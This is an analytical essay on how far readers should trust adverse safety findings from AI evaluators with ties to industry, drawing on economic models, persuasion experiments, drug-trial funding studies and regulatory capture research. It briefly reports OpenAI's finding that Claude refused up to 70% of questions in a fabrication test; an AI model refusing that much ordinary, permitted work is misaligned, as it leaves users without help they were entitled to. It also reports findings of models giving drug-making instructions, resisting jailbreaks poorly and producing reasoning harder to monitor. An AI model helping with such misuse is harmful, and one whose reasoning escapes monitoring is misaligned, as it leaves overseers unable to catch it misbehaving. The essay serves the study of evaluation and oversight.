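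Such a reversal is more likely when the change is large and rare, needs public approval, and has results far enough off that voters have to judge it by the proposal itself. Cukierman and Tommasi find that right-wing parties are more likely to carry out moderate right-wing policies, while left-wing parties are more likely to carry out extreme right-wing ones. They acknowledge exceptions, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations in Britain.

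For an evaluator, ε would be a change of attitude that readers can't see, such as one caused by a quarrel with the company over fees. The more likely such a change seems, the less readers can learn about the AI system from a surprising warning. The comparison fails in one respect, because a governing party in the model must carry out its proposal if it wins re-election and therefore can't make one just for show. A verdict doesn't commit an evaluator to anything, and the evaluator may lose nothing by issuing it.

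### How fear of looking biased distorts advice

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyses advice that carries no direct penalty for the adviser. Its example is a social scientist who is not racist but thinks affirmative action is a bad policy. Saying so would make her look racist, and policymakers would then discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong, only to keep her influence. An honest evaluator with well-known ties to an AI company faces the same problem when it finds that the company's model is safe.

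In Morris's model, applied to AI, a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the evaluator's tests give the right answer with a fixed probability of, say, 75%. The reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator is honest and a 50% chance that it is biased and wants every system to look safe. The reader acts on the evaluator's verdict, then learns whether the system was safe and revises their opinion of the evaluator. The evaluator then reports to the same reader on another system.

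Suppose honest evaluators report what they find and biased ones always issue a clean verdict. The first row of the table shows how the reader's trust, the probability that the evaluator is honest, changes from an initial 50%.

| Bias the reader suspects | Warning proves right | Warning proves wrong | Clean verdict proves right | Clean verdict proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the company only | 100% | 100% | 43% | 20% |
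| Equally likely towards or against it | 60% | 33% | 60% | 33% |

If the only bias readers suspect is towards the company, they trust the evaluator less after a clean verdict and more after a warning, whether or not the finding is correct. An honest evaluator that wants people to listen next time is therefore tempted to report dangers it hasn't found. This undermines premise 2, that a friendly leaning raises the reporting threshold, because here the appearance of friendliness lowers it. A warning from such an evaluator then doesn't indicate especially strong evidence.

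The second row comes from a variation that Morris discusses, in which the biased evaluator may lean either way. Neither verdict then looks more honest than the other, so the evaluator gains trust by being right. This is somewhat reassuring for METR, whose critics suspect it of both leanings. But Morris warns that the result depends on having only two possible verdicts. With a finer scale, evaluators would cluster in the middle to avoid looking biased in either direction, and readers would lose information in a different way.

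Morris's result also depends on nobody being able to check the expert's judgement. If an evaluator could show afterwards what its tests had found, concern for its reputation would keep it honest. AI evaluators can partly do this by publishing test records, but a judgement about whether a company's safety practices are adequate is harder to prove.

### Criticising small faults to gain trust on large ones

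A biased evaluator can also exploit its readers' suspicion. It might criticise a company for minor faults in a chatbot so that people will believe it later, when it reports that the company's next model can't help anyone build a weapon. In Morris's model, biased advisers sometimes build their reputation by admitting a truth they would rather hide. They do this mostly when people are unsure whether to trust them, because one more verdict changes few minds about an adviser people already trust or distrust strongly. An evaluator whose leaning is disputed therefore has the most to gain from a show of independence.

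The trick works less well the more often biased evaluators use it. In the example above, a warning proved the evaluator was honest because biased evaluators never issued one. If they reported half of the dangers they found, a warning would raise the reader's trust to only 67%. If they reported all of them, trust would stay at 50%.

Morris also proves that when the later decision matters enough compared with the current one, the first verdict conveys no information. Honest evaluators become so keen to look independent that their warnings mean little, biased evaluators have no reason to behave differently, and the reader ignores both. This result fits well when an evaluator judges small faults now and large ones later, so a rational reader who understands the situation should give the evaluator no credit for complaining about trifles. Cukierman and Tommasi's result on moderate policies supports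 the same conclusion, because mild criticism is within the normal range for a friendly evaluator and needs no special explanation.

Real readers may be easier to impress. Staged criticism can also be true. A chatbot's minor faults may be real and worth fixing, whatever the evaluator's motive for reporting them. Staged criticism does harm if it leads people to believe a later false reassurance about something serious.

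A company could stage criticism too, by letting evaluators publish minor findings and holding back the serious ones. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over these publications. The companies were reportedly concerned about trade secrets, which is a legitimate reason and not evidence of staging. But the same control would make staging possible, and Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether anyone has softened or withheld negative findings.

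### When one AI company tests another

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results simultaneously that August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise a collaboration. A reader might therefore see each company as a sympathetic evaluator of the other, since both would suffer if the public came to fear AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also fierce competitors. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater", according to Fortune (2026). A reader who mistakes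 such a rival for a sympathetic evaluator will give its criticism too much weight.

Which interest matters depends on the finding. A finding that all advanced models share a dangerous flaw hurts the tester along with everyone else, while a finding that the rival's model is worse helps the tester sell its own. OpenAI's main criticisms of Claude were of the second kind. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts. OpenAI acknowledged that the refusals showed an awareness of uncertainty, and that its own models refused less often but invented more. However, it stressed that refusals made Claude less useful, and the report's opening paragraph advertised the improvements in OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.

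Praise for a rival is more credible because it goes against the tester's commercial interest. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly in its tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI reported that Claude did slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. This was a smaller concession than it looks. OpenAI explained that its testers had designed the attacks to work on its own models, so Claude's resistance was unsurprising.

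In the same exchange, Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Such a finding is expected from a rival. But OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic had identified areas where its models had room for improvement, and VentureBeat reports that both companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 open to misuse. Since OpenAI and its competitor agree on the fault, rivalry can't be the whole explanation for the finding.

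Reciprocal testing may also make both sides more cautious, since a company that publishes a harsh report can expect one in return. This would raise the threshold for reporting a problem and give any criticisms they do publish more weight, but an outsider can't tell how far caution offsets rivalry. The question may come up again, since The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes plans for another exchange. Elon Musk also suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese companies could review each other's models, though Curi reports that some people think the competition makes this unlikely.

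### Three conditions for a finding against interest

For an adverse finding to count as reluctant testimony, it must meet three conditions:

1. The audience knows the source's leaning, and the finding goes against it.
2. Publishing the finding costs the source more than it gains, for example in access, fees or sales.
3. The fault is serious enough that a source protecting the company would have preferred to keep quiet about it.

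METR's report on OpenAI's monitoring system concerns a serious fault, but its critics disagree about which way METR leans. It is also uncertain whether criticizing OpenAI hurts METR. METR could lose access to OpenAI's systems, but an evaluator accused of being too close to the companies may gain more from a reputation for toughness. OpenAI lost nothing by criticizing Claude. Admitting faults in its own models hurt it a little, but by then it had launched GPT-5 and could present those faults as largely in the past.

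OpenAI's 2026 statement that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Everyone knows that OpenAI wants to sell Astra, the statement gives customers and regulators a reason to hesitate, and reading a model's reasoning is one way to catch it misbehaving. But OpenAI released the model anyway, so it presumably expected the admission to do it little harm.

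## What persuasion experiments have found

Chiang and Knight's endorsement data do not show whether a reluctant source persuades people more than a neutral one. An experiment can test this by giving randomly assigned groups the same message from different sources. But most experiments on reluctant testimony compare the reluctant source with a biased one, whose interests or sympathies favour what it says. For a warning about an AI system, the biased source might be a rival company.

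A reluctant source can persuade more than a hostile one without persuading more than a neutral one. The threshold model predicts that a warning will move readers most when it comes from a sympathetic evaluator, less from a neutral one, and least from a hostile one. But readers who ignored hostile evaluators and treated the other two alike would also believe the sympathetic evaluator more than the hostile one. Only an experiment with a neutral source tests the claim about AI evaluators, and there are few of these.

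### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

Experiments with biased sources are still useful because they show how people reason about a speaker's motives. In a study by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), students read about a small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. Major changes might cause the company financial problems, and gradual ones might permanently pollute the local river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a pro-environment campaign speech. Wood (1978) explains in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* that some students learned about the lawyer's past ties to industrial or environmental interests. Some learned whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and tourism businesses.

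These two kinds of information lead people to expect two kinds of bias. A speaker has a knowledge bias if his background, or the limited information he has seen, distorts his picture of the facts. He has a reporting bias if something makes him unwilling to say what he thinks, such as an audience whose votes he wants. Students thought the lawyer was sincere but wrong about the facts when his speech matched his past ties, and insincere when it matched the audience's wishes. In both cases he persuaded them less than when his speech went against what they expected.

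An AI evaluator may have a knowledge bias if it sees only what the company shows it or shares the company's confidence in its safeguards. It may have a reporting bias if it fears losing access or fees. METR's refusal of company money answers a suspicion of reporting bias, but a critic could accept that METR's staff are honest and still think their social circle has given them mistaken views. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) support the distinction in *Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy*, noting that consumers see bias and untrustworthiness as different things.

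Wood connects the lawyer experiment with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Under the discounting principle, people are less likely to think the facts explain a statement when the speaker's bias could explain it. Under the augmentation principle, people who see a speaker overcome a bias conclude that the facts must be especially strong. Both principles predict that a reluctant source will persuade more than a biased one. Under discounting alone, however, reluctant and neutral sources would be equally persuasive, since neither has a bias that would explain the warning, so the claim that sympathetic evaluators persuade more than neutral ones depends on augmentation.

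### Trust and careless reading

In one of the earliest of these experiments, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) studied how to make a low-prestige speaker more persuasive. They found that people trusted a speaker more when he argued against his own interest. Priester and Petty (1995) asked whether people then check the speaker's arguments less. They varied both the quality of the arguments and whether the speaker took the expected position. Careful readers should find strong arguments much more persuasive than weak ones, so they could use the size of that gap to judge how carefully people were reading.

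Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) summarise the result in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*. Strong arguments had less of an advantage over weak ones when the speaker took an unexpected position, mainly among people less inclined to think hard. People who enjoy thinking checked the arguments whether or not the position was expected. A reluctant warning about an AI model may therefore convince some readers even if the tests behind it were poor, which would make the staged criticism described above more effective.

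Petty and colleagues then found an exception. They had noticed that in all the earlier experiments the surprising speaker gave up a personal benefit. In their first experiment, 66 white students read the opening of an essay by "Bill Johnston", a Black student, about who should get a university scholarship. In one version, only one person could win, and Johnston recommended either himself or another finalist. In the other, only one group could win, and he recommended either minority students or the children of alumni, a group he didn't belong to.

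Students trusted Johnston more when he gave up the scholarship himself. When he argued against his own group, they were surprised but trusted him no more than when he argued for it. Petty and colleagues suggest that such a speaker can look disloyal as well as selfless. In a second experiment, people examined the arguments more closely when the speaker argued against the group's interest.

If these findings carry over to AI, the effect of a warning depends on why the evaluator is close to the company. A company that reports a fault in its own model acts against its own interests, as does an evaluator that risks losing its fees. An evaluator whose only tie is that its staff share friends and an outlook with the company's employees is arguing against its group. Readers may examine its warning more carefully without trusting it more, which should still help if the warning is well supported.

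### Reluctant sources against neutral ones

In the first US presidential debate of 1996, Bill Clinton attacked Bob Dole's tax plan by citing 500 economists, whom viewers might have considered neutral, and then Senator Al D'Amato, the co-chair of Dole's own campaign. Clinton said that even D'Amato thought the plan would require deeper cuts to Medicare.

Two laboratory studies suggest that the economists were at least as useful to Clinton as D'Amato was. Arnold and McCroskey (1967) found that people rated neutral sources highest, reluctant sources second and biased sources lowest. Benoit and Kennedy (1999) repeated the comparison with a design meant to correct a flaw in the earlier research. Reluctant and neutral sources both persuaded people more than biased ones did, and did not differ significantly from each other. People also trusted the biased sources less, and had more unfavourable thoughts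 and fewer favourable ones while reading them.

Discounting without augmentation predicts this pattern. People discounted the source with a motive to mislead them but gave no extra credit to the source that had overcome one. The lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a small advantage for the reluctant source. Still, neither study shows any sign of the nearly twofold advantage in the threshold model, and the older study's results point in the opposite direction.

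Wood's experiment, run under Eagly's supervision, comes close to a third test. It included 288 students with an opinion on whether their campus should restrict pornography. Each read an interview in which a student named Jim H. argued against their view. Before the interview, one group read that Jim's opinions on free speech fitted his position on pornography, and another read that they clashed with it. A control group knew nothing about his leanings.

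Jim persuaded people more when his position clashed with his known views than when it fitted them, though the overall effect was only marginally significant. (One sentence in the thesis gives the opposite direction, but the discussion shows that this is a mistake.) Neither group differed significantly from the control group. This is discouraging for the claim, because in the threshold model it is easier to be more persuasive than a source of unknown leaning than to be more persuasive than a neutral one.

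The students' explanations of Jim's position are more favourable to the claim. Compared with the control group, those who read the clashing interview thought factual evidence had influenced him more, as augmentation predicts. But this belief had little effect on their own opinions. They also remembered fewer of his arguments than the control group did, so any extra credit he earned may have led them to read less carefully.

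These results may have occurred because participants could see the speaker's case as well as the conclusion, which in the threshold model reduces the extra weight of a reluctant verdict. The claim may therefore hold better for a bare verdict than for a long report that includes its test results.

### Used cars and the seller's friend

The result most favorable to reluctant sources comes from an experiment on used cars. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked students to value hypothetical cars. For each car, the students saw some combination of the blue book value (a standard guide price) and estimates from people who had inspected and driven it. Each appraiser was a friend of the seller, a friend of the buyer or independent, and had low, medium or high expertise. A low estimate from the seller's friend corresponds to an adverse finding from a sympathetic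 evaluator.

The 70 students who had to judge a fair price corrected for the appraiser's bias. On average, they treated an estimate of $300 as $267 if it came from the seller's friend and as $301 if it came from the independent appraiser. They also discounted the friend's praise, treating an estimate of $700 as $651, compared with $691 from the independent appraiser. They then combined the corrected estimate with the guide price in a weighted average:

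value = (0.08 × 368 + 1 × b + w × s) / (0.08 + 1 + w)

Here b is the guide price and s is the corrected estimate. The weight w depends on the appraiser, and the first term represents a weak initial impression that the car is worth $368. The table applies the published weights to a car with a guide price of $550 that an appraiser values at $300.

| Appraiser's expertise | Weight of independent | Weight of seller's friend | Value after independent's estimate | Value after friend's estimate |
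|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.62 | 0.84 | $451 | $419 |
| Medium | 1.62 | 1.62 | $395 | $375 |
| High | 4.33 | 2.77 | $348 | $343 |

When the source has low or medium expertise, the same bad news lowers the car's value by $20 to $32 more if it comes from the seller's friend than if it comes from an independent source. With high expertise, the difference shrinks to $5 because the students gave the independent expert much more weight. That $5 is less than the formula's typical error of about $10, and for a car with a guide price of $650, the independent expert has a slightly larger effect than the friend.

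AI evaluators are experts, so the last row is the most relevant. It suggests that when an evaluator is friendly, people read its bad news as worse than stated but give less attention to its opinion, and that in this case the two effects cancel out.

The conditions also favoured the reluctant source. The students read an explicit warning that the seller's friend might be optimistic and emphasise the car's good points, whereas few people who read about an AI evaluation have had such a warning. People can also easily correct a dollar estimate by subtracting from it, but a reader who learns only that a model failed a safety test has no number to adjust.

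### The "death panel" rumour

To support the claim, people might most readily cite an experiment about President Obama's health reform. In 2009, opponents spread a false rumour that the reform would set up "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested ways to correct it, drawing partly on Calvert's argument for biased advisers. He suspected that neutral authorities had lost credibility in a polarised country and that a Republican who rejected the rumour would be more convincing.

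In May 2010, about 1,600 Americans in an online panel read either one of four versions of an article or no article at all. The first version contained only the rumour. The second added a correction from non-partisan organisations, including the American Medical Association. The third and fourth kept the correction and also quoted a politician. In one, the Republican senator John Isakson called the idea that the plan would lead to euthanasia "nuts". In the other, the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer called the rumour "a blatant lie". Everyone then answered questions about whether the rumour was true.

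In the full sample, all three corrections worked about equally well. The rumour was that elderly patients would have to discuss euthanasia with officials, and each correction raised the share of people who rejected it by about ten percentage points compared with the rumour alone. The Republican and non-partisan versions were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.90, meaning that if both had the same effect, a difference at least this large would occur 90% of the time).

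Berinsky concentrated on the 55% of people who had passed two attention checks. Cooperman reports in *How to Handle Rumors* that 46% of this group rejected the euthanasia rumour after reading it without a correction, and 60% did so after reading the non-partisan correction. The share was 69% with Isakson's quotation and 60% with Blumenauer's. The table compares the non-partisan and Republican versions, using further results from *Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform*. The "death panel" rows come from a second question about the same rumour.

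| People and question | Rejected rumour: non-partisan | Rejected rumour: Republican added | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, euthanasia | 60% | 69% | 0.07 |
| Attentive Democrats, euthanasia | 68% | 85% | 0.06 |
| Attentive Republicans, euthanasia | 39% | 61% | 0.006 |
| Attentive, death panels | 57% | 63% | 0.39 |
| Everyone, death panels | 54% | 56% | 0.36 |
| Attentive, death panels, a week later | 58% | 58% | 0.48 |

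The Republican version did at least as well as the non-partisan one in every row, but the difference is clearly significant only among attentive Republicans on the euthanasia question. Republicans' trust in one of their own may partly explain that result. But Berinsky points out that party loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because attentive Democrats also rejected the euthanasia rumour more often after the Republican's quotation (85%) than after the Democrat's (78%). That difference is not statistically significant.

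A more basic problem is that the experiment never tested a reluctant source alone against a neutral one. The Republican version added a quotation to the non-partisan correction, so its readers heard from both kinds of source. It also mentioned that three Republicans had sponsored a similar proposal earlier. An extra quotation doesn't automatically help, since the Democratic version did no better than the non-partisan correction on the euthanasia question. Even so, the experiment shows at most that a reluctant source can strengthen a neutral one. For AI, that would support having a friendly evaluator confirm an independent body's warning, but not having the friendly evaluator replace that body.

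The effect also faded quickly. Berinsky interviewed 699 of the attentive people again about a week later. Rejection of the euthanasia rumour had fallen by about ten points among those who had read the Republican correction. That correction was still the most effective on that question, but the differences between versions were no longer statistically significant. On the death panel question, the Republican, Democratic and non-partisan corrections all ended at 58%, only two points above the group that had read nothing.

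Rejecting the rumour also did little to increase support for the health reform. Among attentive people, 48% supported the reform after the Republican correction, 46% after the non-partisan one and 37% after the Democrat's. Berinsky ran a second experiment that autumn with 1,000 people, but every correction in it came from the Republican, so it did not test a neutral source.

### Doctors and industry-funded drug trials

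Drug trials are a closer parallel to AI evaluations because the readers are professionals and the company's interest is obvious. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) showed doctors summaries of three made-up drug trials, varying the scientific rigour and the funding disclosures. Doctors had less confidence in industry-funded trials and were less willing to act on them, however rigorous the trial was. According to a summary by the New England Journal of Medicine, they had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency.

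The study shows that experts discount a source with a known interest, even when the methods are good. But one of its main measures was whether doctors would prescribe the drug, so it is better evidence of how people treat a sympathetic evaluator's favourable findings than its adverse ones. The setting may also have encouraged scepticism, since the 269 doctors knew that the trials were fictional and that the study was about the effect of funding disclosures, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012).

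Other experiments have found much less discounting. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing either one has a large effect on doctors' confidence in a study's conclusions. Readers who don't discount an interested source's favourable findings have little reason to give extra weight to its adverse ones.

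The most direct evidence on that second point comes from a Dutch study, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019). The researchers sent psychiatrists the abstract of a fictional trial of an antipsychotic drug, "vinquerine", and told them only that the study concerned how psychiatrists evaluate research. The abstract had four versions. In two, the new drug worked better than olanzapine, a standard treatment, and had few side effects. In the other two, it worked no better and had important side effects. One version of each pair disclosed that a drug company had paid for the trial and that the second author was a consultant for the company.

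This design can test the claim because it varies both the source's interest and the direction of the verdict. If readers found reluctant testimony more persuasive, company funding should have made the negative result more credible, or at least reduced its credibility less than that of the positive one. The 393 psychiatrists in the analysis showed no such pattern (p = 0.99 for credibility and p = 0.41 for clinical relevance). Company funding had almost no effect of any kind. Funded trials had an average credibility score of 4.6 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for the others.

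The psychiatrists did rate the negative result as more credible than the positive one, at 5.1 versus 4.3. Tijdink and colleagues think this is because psychiatrists know that journals publish too many positive results. The psychiatrists seem to have distrusted positive results in drug research generally, rather than the company that paid for the trial.

When asked afterwards, these expert readers strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results, with an average score of 8 out of 10. Yet those who distrusted industry funding most were no harder on the funded abstracts than anyone else. Premise 3 of the argument is that the audience allows for an evaluator's leaning when it reads the verdict. These readers knew about the leaning and had the disclosure on the page, but made no visible allowance for it.

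The comparison has two weaknesses. Some psychiatrists may have skimmed past the disclosure, which can happen with real reports too. And the abstracts for trials without company funding had no disclosure, instead of naming an independent sponsor, so the psychiatrists may have suspected that a company had funded those trials too.

### Warnings about AI

No experiment appears to have given people the same warning about an AI system from a sympathetic evaluator and a neutral one. The closest is a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, a leading academic and textbook author; Bill Joy, who wrote about technology more broadly; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential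 risk.

The survey was designed to compare arguments rather than messengers. Russell's passage argues that AI could escape human control, while Aschenbrenner's describes a vivid near-future scenario. If one passage moved the experts more than the other, the reason could be the author, the argument or the style. A test of the claim would need to keep the text the same, change only the evaluator's name and ties, and include a verdict that found no problems for comparison. Until someone runs that test, the Dutch trial is the best guide to how an official might read a system card, because the psychiatrists were also professionals judging a short technical summary from a source with a commercial interest.

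## How closeness to industry weakens scrutiny

Premise 5 is that the leaning toward industry that may make an evaluator's warnings more convincing also reduces what the evaluator looks for or reports. The persuasion experiments don't test this premise because they are about how readers respond. Most research on this problem is about government regulators who come to serve the industry they oversee.

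### Accounts of regulatory capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulatory capture as an industry's deliberate, repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards what the industry wants. An agency that is lenient because it made a mistake or lacks staff isn't captured in this sense.

The idea that regulators come to side with the industries they oversee is older than the term "regulatory capture". In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railroads through the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". The political scientist Marver Bernstein drew on this letter in his 1955 book on regulatory commissions, which described their life cycle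 as gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, summarise his theory that agencies grow rigid as they age, lose general political support and end up captured. If Bernstein was right, an AI institute founded at a time of public alarm will be toughest in its early years. In Weingast's (1978) model, producers dominate an agency once voters stop rewarding politicians for acting on the issue, but the agency may revive if voters start to care again.

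In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself and that the rules mainly serve its interests. He expected every industry with enough political power to use the state to keep out new rivals. For example, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, US states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railroads carried freight only short distances and so faced the greatest threat from trucking. The article became the classic statement of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

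A regulator of the kind Stigler described may be very strict, since expensive rules protect established companies from smaller rivals. A large AI company could benefit from costly mandatory tests for the same reason. The usual worry about AI evaluators is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or enforced less. They also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. Weak capture, which they suspect is fairly common, reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves some. By the same reasoning, a friendly evaluator may be worse than a neutral one but still better than none.

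*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how officials can adopt an industry's outlook without bribes or job offers. They are more likely to accept a position from someone they see as part of their own group (identity), someone they look up to (status) or someone in their social network (relationships). Kwak supports the first two with experiments. Swiss officers in training, whom the army had assigned to platoons at random, trusted members of their own platoon more than others. In another study, people offered more money to the "stars" of a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect chosen the stars at random.

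Kwak's best example is from 2010, when staff preparing a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, explaining that they worked for the bank's existing regulator. Regulators kept teams on site at large banks, much as an embedded evaluator works inside an AI company.

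Identity can also turn an official against an industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who probably took their jobs to protect the environment. METR's critics suspect something similar when they bring up effective altruism.

### How much proof an accusation needs

Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because there are always other explanations for what someone believes. Carpenter and Moss think people already allege capture too readily. They ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

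- set out a view of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited isn't enough to show that it weakened scrutiny. Even Olney's letter falls short, since it shows only that one interested observer predicted the commission would take the railroads' side. Many complaints about AI evaluators have the same weakness. METR's staff ties give it a possible reason to favour the companies, but they don't show that a company steered METR or that any of its verdicts came out milder as a result.

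This standard is appropriate for deciding whether to blame an industry, but it is too demanding for a reader who only wants to know how far to trust a favourable verdict, because an evaluator's judgement can be biased without anyone intending it.

### Six points at which closeness can act

Suppose an evaluator with friends at an AI company agrees to test whether a new model can break into computer networks. Its sympathies could lead it to test the model's hacking ability but not whether the model hides what it is doing, a question the company would find more awkward. It might give up after two days of failed attempts when a different approach on the third day would have worked. It might also accept limited access rather than ask for internal records, because asking could strain the relationship.

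Once it has results, an evaluator close to industry may require more evidence before reporting a finding, such as five successful break-ins where an outsider would require three. It may also choose softer wording, writing "some capability in limited settings" when it could have written "broke into a company network". It might also delay publication until after the model's release or leave a finding out.

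Closeness to industry can weaken an evaluator's scrutiny without making the evaluator dishonest. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) examines why accounting firms approved the misleading accounts of companies such as Enron. It argues that most professionals in this position don't notice the pressure building up on them, a process it calls "moral seduction". People who want to reach a conclusion concentrate on evidence that supports it, and they examine contrary evidence more critically when they can't ignore it. The same bias can therefore make an evaluator look less closely for problems and demand more evidence before reporting them.

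Moore and colleagues add that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Auditors are exposed to this bias because they only judge whether a client's accounts follow the rules. An AI evaluator is in a similar position when it reviews a company's own safety report, as METR did with Anthropic's report on sabotage.

Small concessions can also lead to larger ones. Moore and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, how this might have happened at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and objecting would mean explaining the earlier approval. In the third, the auditor accepts a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, both are covering up what they did in earlier years. An AI evaluator that cleared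 one model despite a worrying result would face the same temptation when the next model did slightly worse.

At hearings in 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission looked for an email or memo that would prove auditors had knowingly slanted their work. The accounting industry replied that there was no evidence that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues compare looking for such evidence to asking for proof that smoking caused a particular patient's lung cancer. If the bias is unconscious, auditors would not have recorded it in an email or memo.

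Experiments support the claim that such bias is sincere. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party influenced people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. In the terms used for the experiment with the lawyer running for mayor, this is more a knowledge bias than a reporting bias, so an evaluator's promise to report honestly would not correct it.

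### What half a search costs

In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, 20 of them dangerous, the sympathetic evaluator had a higher reporting threshold than the neutral one. A third evaluator uses the neutral threshold but tests only 50 systems properly and clears the other 50 after a brief look. If the 50 it tests include 10 dangerous systems and 40 safe ones, it flags 8 of the dangerous systems (80%) and 4 of the safe ones (10%). Over all 100 systems, it flags 40% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones.

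The table adds two evaluators. One searches as hard as the neutral evaluator but withholds the adverse findings strong enough to have convinced the sympathetic evaluator too. The other searches half as hard and applies the higher threshold.

| Evaluator | Dangerous systems flagged | Safe systems flagged | Belief in danger after an adverse finding | Dangerous systems missed | Belief in danger after a clean verdict |
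|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 8 | 67% | 4 | 5% |
| Higher threshold | 8 | 0.8 | 91% | 12 | 13% |
| Half the search | 8 | 4 | 67% | 12 | 14% |
| Strongest findings withheld | 8 | 7.2 | 53% | 12 | 14% |
| Half the search and higher threshold | 4 | 0.4 | 91% | 16 | 17% |

The evaluator that searches half as hard misses 12 dangerous systems instead of 4, and its adverse findings are no more convincing than the neutral evaluator's. How convincing an adverse finding is depends on the ratio between the rates at which the evaluator flags dangerous and safe systems. The neutral evaluator flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, a ratio of 8. The odds of danger before any test are 1 to 4, so a flag raises them to 2 to 1, or a 67% probability. Halving the search halves both rates, so the ratio is still 8. The higher threshold cuts false alarms by a much larger proportion than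 correct warnings, which raises the ratio to 40 and the odds after a flag to 10 to 1, or 91%.

Searching half as hard thus has the same effect as withholding a random half of the adverse findings, as in the earlier example. The public hears fewer warnings, and the ones it hears are no more convincing. Withholding the strongest findings is worse, because the public then hears only the doubtful ones. So closeness to industry makes an adverse finding more convincing only if it leads evaluators to raise their reporting threshold or do something equivalent, such as withhold the weakest findings.

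An evaluator might instead spread its reduced effort over all 100 systems. In the threshold model, running half as many independent trials on each system narrows the gap between dangerous and safe systems from about 2.1 standard deviations to 1.5. If the evaluator still flags 10% of the safe systems, it catches about 12 of the 20 dangerous ones, and a flagged system has only a 59% chance of being dangerous. The evaluator therefore issues fewer warnings than the neutral evaluator, and its warnings are less convincing.

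Readers can't tell from the number of warnings whether an evaluator requires strong evidence or just doesn't search very hard. Out of 100 systems, the evaluator with the higher threshold issues about 9 adverse findings, the one that searches half as hard issues 12, and the neutral one issues 24. A reader who assumes that an evaluator that rarely criticises must have strong evidence when it does would be right only about the first. The difference would show up only in their false alarms, which make up one in eleven of the first evaluator's warnings and one in three of the second's.

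### Regulators who avoid complaints

An evaluator may be too lenient even if it has no sympathy for the company. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) models a regulator who wants to make good decisions but also wants to look competent. The company knows whether a decision was right, and it complains in public if the regulator was wrongly tough but keeps quiet if the regulator was wrongly generous. Able regulators can tolerate this risk because their tough decisions are usually right. Less able ones sometimes make a generous decision against their own evidence to hide how unreliable their judgement is.

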